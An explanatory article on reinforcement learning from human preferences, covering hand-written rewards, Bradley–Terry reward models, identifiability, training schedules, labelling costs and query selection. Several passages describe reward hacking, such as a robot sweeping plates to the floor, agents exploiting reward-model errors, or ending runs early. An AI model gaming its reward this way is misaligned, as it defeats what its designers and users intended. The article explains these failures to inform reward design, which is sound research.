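# Reinforcement learning from human preferences: learning a reward from human judgements of behaviour

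## Why is it hard to write a reward function by hand?

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a computer system towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People watch pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and say which clip in each pair is better. A neural network learns from their answers to score any moment of behaviour, and the system learns to behave in ways that score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and developers later applied it to language models. The method addresses a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies on a programmer to write the goal as a formula. Programmers have had trouble doing this.

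### A one-legged robot

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. One of its standard test problems is Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator. The details here come from *Hopper*, a page in the non-profit Farama Foundation's documentation for its simulated tasks.

The robot moves in two dimensions and has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. The system being trained is called the *agent*. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, it receives an *observation*, which for Hopper is a list of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. It then outputs an *action*, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the turning force at each hinge. The simulator calculates how the body moves and produces the next observation. The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that maps each observation to an action. A run ends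 when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds), and the full sequence of observations and actions in a run is called a *trajectory*.

Nothing in this arrangement makes hopping better than falling over. For that the agent needs a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each step. Hopper's hand-written reward is short:

reward = 1 (while upright) + forward speed − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

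Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three forces, speed is in metres per second, and "upright" means that the torso is more than 0.7 metres off the ground and tilts by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Training consists of running the policy many times and adjusting the network so that actions with high rewards after them become more probable. The quantity to maximise is the sum of the rewards over a run, averaged over the chance events in it. Most algorithms count later rewards slightly less, so that the sum is

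r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ a little below 1.

Leaving that discount aside, a robot that stands still for the whole run collects about 1,000 points, and one that averages a metre per second collects about 2,000. The effort term can never subtract more than three points in a run, so the robot can thrash its joints with almost no penalty. Someone chose each of these weights, and together they define the task. With a much heavier penalty on effort, the same learning algorithm would produce a robot that hardly moves. Because of the limit on tilt, even a good backflip ends the run before the robot is halfway round.

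Even a three-term formula can contain a mistake. Earlier versions of the program added the bonus for staying upright even on steps when the robot was no longer upright, and the maintainers didn't fix this until version 5. The mistake had little effect, because by default the run stops when the robot falls.

### From a wish to a formula over sensor readings

Hopper is an easy case because its goal concerns speed and height, which the simulator stores as exact numbers. The reward can even use information that the agent doesn't receive. It depends on how far the robot moves in each step, although the default observation leaves out the distance the robot has travelled.

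A robot in a real room has only its sensors, and the reward has to come from what they report. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, studied a small robot that has to find its way through a maze. It has eight infra-red sensors with a range of six centimetres, in an arena of 6.4 square metres, so that all places far from a wall look alike to it. Anyone watching from above can see whether the robot is nearing the exit. "Distance to the exit" is nonetheless a number that the robot cannot compute. (The experiment itself took place in a simulator, but Akrour and colleagues withheld such information from the robot because they had real machines in mind.)

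Writing a reward function is even harder for household tasks. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is not clear how to build a suitable reward from sensor readings. A programmer can write an approximation, such as a formula that counts the objects a camera detects on the table and rewards a falling count. The robot can bring the count to zero by carrying the plates to a cupboard or by sweeping them onto the floor. Sweeping is quicker, so the robot will tend to learn that through trial and error. A penalty for breakages would discourage this, but the robot could still pile everything on a chair. For the egg, colour is easy to measure, but it is much the same for a soft scramble and a rubbery one.

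In such cases, the agent optimises the formula without doing what its designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. More training makes this worse because the agent only gets better at optimising the formula. The formula matches the designer's intent only for behaviours the designer thought of, and the agent's search goes well beyond those. This is why Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) warn in *Learning through human feedback*, a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour.

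### Other ways to convey a goal

Instead of writing a reward function, one can show the agent what to do. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a person performs the task while a program records each observation and the action the person took. The policy then learns to produce the same action from the same observation. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey of ways people can teach agents, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) name two limits of learning from demonstrations. Some tasks are too hard for people to perform well, and large numbers of good demonstrations are expensive to collect and contain mistakes.

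Demonstrating a behaviour is also hard when the robot's body is unlike a person's. To demonstrate hopping to Hopper, which has one leg and no arms, a person would have to set three hinge forces 125 times a second. Akrour and colleagues describe a harder case in swarm robotics, where many small robots have to achieve something together. The designer knows what the swarm should do but usually doesn't know what any single robot should do, and so can't demonstrate it.

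Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to find a reward function that scores the demonstrated behaviour above the alternatives, then trains an agent on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the agent has a goal to pursue, it can work out what to do in situations the person never demonstrated.

However, demonstrations alone do not determine the goal. A reward that gives the same number to everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration perfectly. Practitioners exclude such rewards by requiring the expert's behaviour to score higher than other behaviour by some margin. They also narrow the search by supplying a few meaningful measurements, such as a car's average speed or how often it leaves the road, but choosing these brings back part of the work of writing a reward by hand. The method also assumes that the expert's performance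 is close to the best possible. Akrour and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, especially when the expert and the robot have different senses and limbs.

People who cannot perform a task may still be able to judge it. In the simplest approach, a person watches the agent and scores each step, and the scores serve as the reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that the trainer then needs only accurate judgement, not skill at the task, but they add that when the agent's body is unfamiliar, it is hard to tell whether a particular action in a particular situation was good. A single step of hopping, for example, can last only eight thousandths of a second, which is too little for a person to judge easily.

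The larger obstacle is the time a person would need to score every step. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison on average. If scoring a single step takes as long, one eight-second run of Hopper needs 50 to 83 minutes of scoring. Training on the video games ran to 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Scoring every step at three seconds each would take some 41,700 hours, or two decades of full-time work, for one agent learning one game. A person who could score the game live at normal speed would still need 23 working weeks, and the simulator, which could run far faster, would be idle for most of that time.

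Training on this scale also occurs outside video games. According to OpenAI's own account of the 2017 work, *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot needed about 70 hours of experience to learn one acrobatic movement, while the person teaching it spent less than an hour. Saving that much of a person's time is possible only if something else provides the reward for most of the agent's experience.

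### Learning from judgements before 2017

People can instead judge a small sample of behaviour, and a program can learn from their judgements how to score the rest. In a 2011 system by Akrour and colleagues, a robot performs a run and an expert ranks it against earlier runs. The program fits a scoring rule to the rankings, and the robot uses that rule to test new policies without asking the expert. The robot then performs the most promising policy for the expert to rank, and the process repeats.

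The scoring rule is simple enough to write out. The program sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar readings, and describes a run by a list u of the fractions of time that the robot spent in each cluster. The score of the run is

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

and the program looks for small weights w that make the better of any two ranked runs outscore the worse by at least 1, with a penalty wherever that is impossible. In the maze, the robot reached the exit after showing the expert 39 policies on average. A search that put every candidate before the expert needed 140. On a problem where two robots had to explore an arena together, the saving was about tenfold.

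A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, improved the choice of what to show next. Many sets of weights are consistent with the expert's answers so far. The program estimates each candidate policy's value by scoring its run and the best run so far under each possible set of weights, then averaging the higher scores. It shows the expert the candidate with the highest value. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small test problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and choosing monthly drug doses in a simple model of cancer treatment.

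In the same experiments, learning from a demonstration took fewer rounds than learning from judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory, found an optimal policy in the second round on the cancer problem and after seven rounds on the car problem. *APRIL*, which used judgements, caught up after fifteen rounds on both. Judgements have the advantage, however, on tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

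In these two systems, an expert had to assess whole runs. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a program that needs only comparisons of short snippets. It shows the expert two snippets that begin from the same situation, typically ten steps long, and the expert says which is closer to the behaviour he or she has in mind. From the answers, the program works out which policies the expert is likely to have in mind. Choosing informative pairs mattered a great deal on some problems. With the underpowered car, it took more than 500 random pairs to match 50 well-chosen ones. The policies were small, with between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers attached to measurements that the researchers had specified, and the method needed a simulator that could start from any situation.

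In all three papers' experiments, a program took the expert's place and answered by a fixed rule. The experiments show that a few dozen consistent judgements can carry enough information to train a simple policy. They could not test whether people's judgements are consistent enough.

Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach of Akrour's group but applied it on a larger scale. Akrour's group had already used small neural networks as policies. Christiano's group also used a neural network to compute the reward, so it no longer had to be a weighted sum of measurements. They describe the earlier measurements as hand-coded, which fits Wilson's work better than Akrour's, where clustering produced them. The tasks grew from problems with about four moving parts to simulated bodies with dozens, and to video games that the agent had to learn from the screen image. People compared clips that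 were one to two seconds long and did not have to begin from the same situation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that its experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group did, for less than ten times the human time. Each comparison therefore took less than a tenth as long, because people saw short clips instead of whole runs. The human time for *APRIL* is hypothetical, since no person did the ranking.

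"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" set four aims for its method. It should work for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily demonstrate it. People with no expertise should be able to teach the agent. The method should scale to problems larger than the valleys and mazes of earlier work. It should also need little human feedback. For agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, this meant using several orders of magnitude less feedback than direct scoring would require.

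## How do human comparisons become a reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every step, but a comparison gives only a single answer about clips a second or two long. A neural network called the *reward model* produces the number for each step. People don't supply the correct numbers, so a program adjusts the network until its numbers, added up over each clip, fit people's choices between clips as well as possible.

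### From scores to probabilities

A clip is a run of consecutive steps from a trajectory. In the video games of Christiano and colleagues it has 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. If the reward model gives the numbers r₁, r₂ and so on to the steps of a clip with k steps, the score of the clip is their sum:

S = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

The sum of rewards over a clip isn't discounted, so a crash at the start counts as much as a crash at the end. This amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when things happen within the clip. Christiano and colleagues think a discounted sum would have been just as reasonable.

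People don't answer with perfect regularity, especially when two clips are nearly as good as each other. The scores should therefore determine how probable each answer is. Suppose that the chances of choosing clip 1 and clip 2 are in the ratio exp(S₁) to exp(S₂). The exponential function keeps both quantities positive even when a score is negative. Since the two chances must add up to 1,

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

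This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(S₁) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With no gap it is one half. Each step with reward r multiplies the odds in favour of its clip by exp(r).

The Elo rating system in chess works in a similar way. Nobody can measure a player's strength directly, so Elo infers it from results and uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate who will win. Here the clips are the players and each comparison is a game. But a chess player plays many games, while most clips appear in only one comparison. The reward model handles this by rating the moments that make up the clips, which also lets it score clips that nobody has judged.

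### A worked example

Suppose the reward model's rewards add up to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.4 for clip 2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. On the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, this difference is a lead of about 139 points.

As the gap grows, the formula's probability approaches 1. People sometimes press the wrong key, however, no matter how obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up to the 2017 work, write the corrected probability as

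P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

In the example, this correction lowers 0.69 to 0.67. Random answers are right half the time, so the correction allows for one wrong answer in twenty even on the easiest questions. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their experiments with people.

The program also needs a measure of how badly a prediction fits an answer. It uses the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −μ₁ ln P′ − μ₂ ln(1 − P′)

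Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's choice, and are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, or 0 and 1 if the person chose clip 2. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.67 = 0.40 if the person agrees with the prediction and −ln 0.33 = 1.11 if not. The program adds up the losses for all comparisons and looks for network weights that make the total small. The table gives the values for other gaps.

| Gap S₁ − S₂ | P | P′ | Loss if the person picks clip 1 | Loss if the person picks clip 2 |
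|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 2.88 |

If the person chose clip 1, the loss falls when S₁ rises or S₂ falls. A small rise in S₁ reduces the loss by 0.29 times the size of the rise. If the person chose clip 2, the loss falls when S₁ falls or S₂ rises, and the multiplier is 0.59, so the loss is about twice as sensitive to the scores after the unexpected answer as after the expected one. Because a score is a plain sum of the rewards at each step, a small change in any one step's reward affects the loss as much as the same change in the clip's score. Each comparison therefore favours raising the rewards of all steps in the chosen clip equally and lowering those in the other clip equally.

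The allowance for random answers matters most when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, an answer that contradicts the prediction would pull with a strength of 0.99 under the plain formula, but only 0.11 with the allowance, because such an answer is probably a mistake. A single wrong key press therefore has little effect on a well-supported score.

Labellers can also answer "tie" or "can't tell". For a tie, μ₁ and μ₂ are both one half, and the loss is smallest when the scores are equal. In the example, a tie would lower S₁ and raise S₂. The program discards every "can't tell". For a task with a swinging pendulum, for example, Christiano and colleagues warned labellers to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the side of the screen.

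Even a perfect prediction of a tie has a loss of 0.69, so the total loss can't reach zero when there are ties. Ibarz and colleagues found that the lowest possible loss varied widely between games. It was high in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and two clips often contain none. A reward model can still be good when its loss is well above the minimum. In the racing game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum, but the model's rewards still followed the game score closely. Points in Enduro build up continuously with the car's speed, and the program that supplied the answers preferred one clip to another even if it scored only one point more. The reward model missed many of these tiny differences but learned to recognise important events such as crashes.

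### From whole clips to single moments

Each comparison pushes the predicted reward equally at all 25 steps of a clip, even though perhaps only three influenced the person's choice. It takes many comparisons to identify the steps that mattered.

Suppose that each clip is two steps long, that a robot can only hop, stand or fall in each step, and that all three actions start with a reward of zero. A person prefers a clip of a hop and a stand to a clip of two stands. Hopping gets one push up. Standing gets one push up from the chosen clip and two pushes down from the other, for a net push of one down. The person then prefers two stands to a stand and a fall, so standing gets two pushes up and one down, and falling gets one down. If the program adds up the pushes from both answers before adjusting the rewards, hopping moves up by one, standing stays at zero and falling moves down by one. The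 person never judged a single step, and no clip contained both a hop and a fall.

The method works because the reward model must give the same number to the same moment wherever it occurs. When two clips are compared, anything they have in common cancels out. Over many comparisons, the rewards of moments that appear equally often in chosen and rejected clips stay roughly the same, while the rewards of moments that influence people's choices keep rising or keep falling. A neural network also gives similar numbers to similar inputs, so one answer affects the rewards of many moments that the person never saw.

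Labellers have to judge only what happens in the clip. Christiano and colleagues told theirs to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, such as whether it had more lives left or had reached a later level. If a labeller had preferred a clip because of an earlier success, the credit would have gone to steps in the clip that had nothing to do with that success.

The timing of the learned reward is somewhat imprecise. A moment that often comes just before a good event appears in the same clips, so its reward rises too. Ibarz and colleagues checked the timing by comparing the learned reward with the game score over short and long stretches of play. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, the reward model trained on people's answers did not reliably distinguish changing one tile from changing two within 25 steps. Over 1,000 steps, its totals matched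 the game score well.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Many different reward functions fit the same human answers. The simplest example is adding a constant c to the reward of every step. If two clips are each 25 steps long, both scores rise by 25c, so the difference between them and the predicted probabilities stay the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine c, however many are collected.

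Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if all runs have the same length, because every policy's total changes by the same amount, but it can change which behaviour earns the most if a run can end early. Suppose a reward model gives −0.1 to each step in which a robot hops along and −0.3 to each step in which it topples over. Hopping for a full run of 1,000 steps earns −100, while toppling within 20 steps, which ends the run, earns −6, so the agent does best by falling over at once. Adding 1 to every step changes the totals to 900 and 14, so hopping becomes best. Both reward models fit a person's preference for hopping equally well.

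Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the games, they hid the signals that a life or a game was over, so the agent experienced one continuous run. They explain that an early ending reveals information about the task, and they wanted human answers to be the agent's only guidance.

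When a run ends can provide enough information to solve the whole task, according to the documentation of the open-source reward-learning library imitation. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole, and the run ends when the pole falls, so any positive constant reward will teach it to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the run ends when an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative constant reward will teach the agent to get there. A reward model that has learned only whether rewards should be positive or negative would appear to succeed on either task. By default, the library does not allow training an agent from comparisons on tasks where runs vary in length.

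Removing the endings has a drawback, however. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface before its air runs out, and the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to surface. Without the endings, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and an agent could more than make up for it by using the extra time to shoot enemies.

The labellers' answers carry some information about the scale of the rewards, because scale affects the predicted probabilities. In the worked example, doubling every reward widens the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. But this information mostly reflects how consistent the labellers are. If they always chose the clip with the higher score, doubling the rewards would always improve the fit, and only the limits that the program places on the network would stop the rewards from growing.

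Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect how well the agent learns, because the learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the reward model's output to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games. For the games, they could have changed the learning algorithm's settings instead, but rescaling let them keep the settings already used with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they found by trial, and recalculated the scaling every 100,000 steps. They describe the scaling as important for stable training.

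The rescaling has to stay separate from the fitting because it would otherwise change the reward differences that the formula turns into probabilities. The software described in imitation's *Reward Networks* applies it only when the reward is used to train or evaluate an agent. Subtracting the mean also sets the constant c. It makes the reward for every below-average step negative, so in a task that can end early, an agent that is doing badly could increase its total reward by ending the run.

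A reward learned from video comparisons also can't account for anything the videos don't show. Hopper's hand-written reward includes a small penalty for effort, but a viewer can't see the forces in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed such penalties from their robot tasks for this reason.

### Which rewards can comparisons identify?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what could be learned from comparisons under ideal conditions. They considered an unlimited number of answers that follow the assumed rule exactly, in an environment with a finite number of states (situations) and actions.

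Their strongest result concerns comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula and may involve clips of any length. These determine the reward of every step that can occur, including the constant. The proof compares a clip of one step with a clip of no steps, whose score is zero. If P is the probability that a person prefers the single step, its reward is

r = ln(P / (1 − P))

(They also allow for differences in how closely people follow the scores, which divides the result by a known factor.) In practice, labellers never see an empty clip, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the constant. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what comparisons can identify when clip length is restricted.

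If people compare only whole runs from the start, more remains undetermined. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When the changes are added up over an endless run, each state's number appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, except for −Φ(s₀) from the starting state. If Φ is the same in all starting states, every run's total changes by the same amount and no comparison can detect it. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*, and it never alters which policies are best, so the ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Adding a constant to every step is a special case, but only if runs never end. The definition requires Φ to be zero in a state that ends the run, which rules out using the same non-zero number everywhere.

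Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent answers reveal less about the reward than answers with Bradley–Terry noise. With noise, the proportion of people who choose the better clip shows how much better it is, whereas a labeller who always chooses the higher score shows only the order. Ibarz and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, where most of the answers came from a program that consulted the game score. Such a program chooses the higher-scoring clip whether the scores are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if other comparisons happen to link those clips through rewards of intermediate size.

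Knowing the order of outcomes is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but not between gambles. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 10 points or a gamble with an even chance of nothing or a larger prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 5.5 points on average and the agent should refuse it. If the prize is 100, the gamble is worth 50 and the agent should accept. The order of 0, 10 and the prize is the same in both cases, so the agent can't decide from comparisons that show only the order. According to Skalse and colleagues, if people compared gambles, the rewards that fit their answers would differ only in ways that don't affect which policy is best in the given environment. But people who compare short clips of behaviour aren't comparing gambles.

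The advantage of noisy answers depends on conditions that experiments don't meet. Finding the exact probability for a pair of clips would require asking about the same pair many times, and the noise would have to follow the formula. A real data set has hundreds or thousands of answers, mostly about different pairs, so the reward model has to estimate the sizes of reward differences from similar pairs. Even under ideal conditions, comparisons give no information about steps that can't occur in the training environment. With only a few hundred real answers, they also give no information about most behaviour that labellers haven't seen, and the rewards the model assigns to that behaviour depend on how the network generalises.

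### The networks and the risk of overfitting

For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used a small network with two layers of 64 units. It receives the observation and the action as numbers, although the labeller judges a video. For Hopper, which has eleven observations and three forces as input, the network has about 5,200 adjustable weights. A simpler formula would have been enough for the standard robot tasks, whose true rewards contain nothing more complicated than squares and products of the measurements. They chose a network so that the same program could also learn behaviours whose reward nobody could write down.

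For the games, the input is the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which detect the same small visual patterns anywhere in the image, feed a layer of 64 units, which produces a single number. The agent's action is not part of the input. Many games show the score on the screen, and a network could have learned to read it instead of what good play looks like. So Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black area, and in Enduro they also hid the speedometer.

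The robot experiments with human labellers used 700 comparisons, far fewer than the number of weights in the network. A network this large can overfit, memorising the answers without learning anything that applies to new clips. To reduce this risk, the program sets aside a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and tests the network on them. It also adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, which favours smoother reward functions, and adjusts this penalty during training. In the version that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the penalty grows by 0.1% per learning step while the loss on the held-out comparisons is more than 50% above the loss on the training comparisons. It shrinks at the same rate while the difference is below 10%, which suggests that the penalty is too strong. For the games, both groups also switched off random parts of the network during training, and Ibarz and colleagues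 added random noise to the images.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried to learn more from the few thousand answers they had. They let the policy and the reward model share weights, since both must learn to interpret the same screen, but this made training unstable. Starting from a network already trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games.

Christiano and colleagues didn't rely on a single network. They trained three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs. Because the constant and the scale of each network are partly arbitrary, they normalised each output before averaging, so that a network with large numbers could not dominate the others. (They also used disagreement between the networks to choose which clips to show people.)

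Averaging several reward networks can help with behaviour that the comparisons don't cover. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The agent spent most of its time in that room, so there were few comparisons about the other, and single networks sometimes gave unjustifiably high rewards to places there. These errors differed from network to network, and averaging five networks reduced them. The test used synthetic labels and a very simple world, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the benefit may not carry over to larger tasks. Ibarz and colleagues went back to a single network for their games, because the ensemble had not improved their choice of clips and it made the reward model slower to update.

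## How is the agent trained, and how much human time does it take?

People can only judge behaviour that the agent produces, and an untrained agent produces little worth judging. At the start of training, a simulated robot twitches and falls over, and people cannot teach it which strides are better until it can take a stride. Christiano and colleagues therefore train the agent and the reward model together, so that people judge new behaviour as the agent improves.

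### Three processes at once

In the first process, the agent acts in the simulator. The reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. The second process cuts clips from the agent's trajectories, sends them in pairs to a person, and stores the person's answers in a database. The third process fits the reward model to these answers and passes the new weights to the first process.

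None of the three processes waits for the others. The agent keeps training on the latest version of the reward model while the labeller is deciding or away. In the video games, the third process uses about one stored answer for every ten steps that the agent takes. Over 50 million steps, it draws a stored answer about five million times, so it uses each of the 5,500 answers about 900 times on average, which is why overfitting is such a concern.

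The drawback is that people don't work at a steady pace. The contractors signed up for time slots, and sometimes had to wait because the server ran out of clips. If someone answers hundreds of questions in one burst, most of the answers concern the agent's behaviour at a single stage of training. Christiano and colleagues list this as one possible reason why human answers often worked slightly less well than synthetic ones in the games.

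### Learning from a reward that changes

Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the same step always gets the same reward, each update of the reward model can change the reward for a step. A movement that got 0.5 an hour ago may now get −0.2.

The reward model changes during training, and how much this matters depends on how long the learning algorithm keeps its experience. An *on-policy* algorithm runs the current policy, uses the results for an update and discards them, so its rewards are always recent. An *off-policy* algorithm stores each step in a large memory called a replay buffer and learns from it many times, so it needs far less experience, but the buffer fills up with rewards from outdated versions of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, advantage actor-critic for the games and trust region policy optimization for the robots.

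A changing reward also makes exploration harder. As a policy improves, its actions usually become less random. If the reward then changes, the agent may no longer try the actions that are now best. Trust region policy optimization limits how far each update can move the policy, which normally keeps the agent's behaviour random enough. Because this limit might not be enough when the reward changes, Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for choosing actions less predictably. For the robots, the bonus was the only setting of the learning algorithm they adjusted.

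### When people give their answers

The first comparisons show behaviour from a policy with random weights, before the agent has learned anything. They make up a quarter of the comparisons for the robots (175 of 700) and 500 of the 5,500 for the games. For the games, the reward model then trains on these comparisons 200 times before the agent starts to train. Without these early comparisons, the agent would begin by maximising meaningless rewards and might settle into a bad policy that later comparisons could not correct.

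Labelling then slows down. After T steps of training on a robot task, the rate of new questions is proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it falls to half its initial value after two million steps, a quarter after six million and a tenth after 18 million. The games use five million in place of two million, and the rate falls in stages. Roughly half of the 5,000 comparisons collected during training arrive in its first fifth.

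The schedule is a compromise between asking most questions at the start and spreading them through training. Early answers affect all the training that follows, but the agent keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip contained. If the answers stop, it can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes in those situations. For the games, Christiano and colleagues also fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a full run, it no longer trained on the first 2,500.

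### What the answers cost

Each comparison in the games shows two clips of 25 steps. The 5,500 comparisons therefore cover

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps

which is 0.55% of the 50 million steps of training, or less if some clips overlap. The reward for the other 99.45% comes from the reward model's generalisation.

At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons for a robot take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 comparisons for a game take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 comparisons at about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Five hours of work at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Renting a computer with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and one day of training cost about $25.

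The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing accounted for $25 of the $61 cost. The estimate assumes cheap labour, however, and counts only the time spent answering, not the five minutes that contractors were asked to spend playing the game first. If the task needs an expert, or if the agent has to learn one particular person's tastes, an hour of answers can cost far more than a day of computing.

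Comparisons also convey little information, which Ibarz and colleagues estimate at only a few hundred bits per person per hour. Someone who answers every four seconds gives 900 answers an hour, and a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. It carries less if the reward model could already predict it, and an answer that was 95% certain in advance carries only 0.29 bits. Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance, though most of the labels in their experiments were synthetic. Asking more informative questions is another way to get more from each hour.

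### Choosing which clips to show

Christiano and colleagues used their three reward networks to choose which pairs of clips to show people. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and each network predicted which clip a person would prefer. The program then showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives a simple formula for this disagreement. If a fraction p of the networks favours the first clip, the disagreement is

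p(1 − p)

which is zero when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. With three networks, this count of votes can take only two values, 0 for a unanimous vote and 2/9 for a split of two to one. It can separate disputed pairs from undisputed ones but can't rank the disputed ones.

The three networks can be uncertain about a pair of clips without disagreeing. If all three predict a probability of one half that the human will prefer the first clip, because the two are equally good, they will learn little from the answer. If one predicts 0.9 and another 0.1, any clear answer will show that at least one is badly wrong.

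Christiano and colleagues' selection rule has had mixed results. When they compared it with random choice in 2017, it made the agent worse on some tasks. This can't be because people find disputed pairs hard to judge, since the labels in that comparison were synthetic. The rule didn't help Ibarz and colleagues either, so they chose clips at random.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a better result for a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah. The program chose its questions from a collection of recorded behaviour. Choosing them by how much the networks disagreed beat choosing them at random, whether the program began with 25, 50 or 100 random questions and whether it added 5, 10 or 20 per round. The advantage was largest with 50 initial questions. The paper's explanation is that 25 answers are too few to train networks whose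 disagreements are informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection. The evidence comes from a single data set, and the behaviour in it didn't change while the program was asking questions.

Ideally, a program would choose the question whose answer would most improve the agent. Calculating this exactly is not feasible, because the program would have to work out how the agent would behave after retraining on each possible answer. Disagreement among the networks instead measures how much an answer would change the reward model. The networks may disagree most about a strange tumble that the agent will never repeat, and an answer about that tumble would not help the agent run better.

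### Exploring first and reusing old experience

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reduced the need for answers mainly by changing how the agent gathers and uses experience. They started with the problem that clips from a random policy are hard to judge and show only a narrow range of behaviour. Their agent explores on its own before anyone answers a question. During this phase, its reward for reaching a state s (the list of measurements that describes its situation) is

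r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the k-th nearest state among all those in the replay buffer. In a region that the agent has visited often, the nearest stored states are close and the reward is low. The agent therefore keeps moving towards unfamiliar states and learns a variety of movements along the way. When people start to compare clips, they have something to compare.

The second change was to use an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic. Each time the reward model changes, the program recalculates the reward of every step in the replay buffer, so the agent can learn from all its past experience using up-to-date rewards. This takes computing time but no human time. Ibarz and colleagues had avoided outdated rewards by storing none and computing them whenever the algorithm drew a step from the buffer.

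After the exploration phase, the program alternates between a short session of questions and a longer period of training. Lee and colleagues considered selecting the questions at random, by disagreement, or by choosing the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half. Later researchers often used *PEBBLE* as a baseline.

### Looking for pairs that people can tell apart

A reward model can be uncertain about a pair of clips because they show nothing to judge. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that hardly moves during a clip. A program that selects uncertain pairs may choose such a clip, and the labeller may then give a wrong answer that teaches the agent nothing useful.

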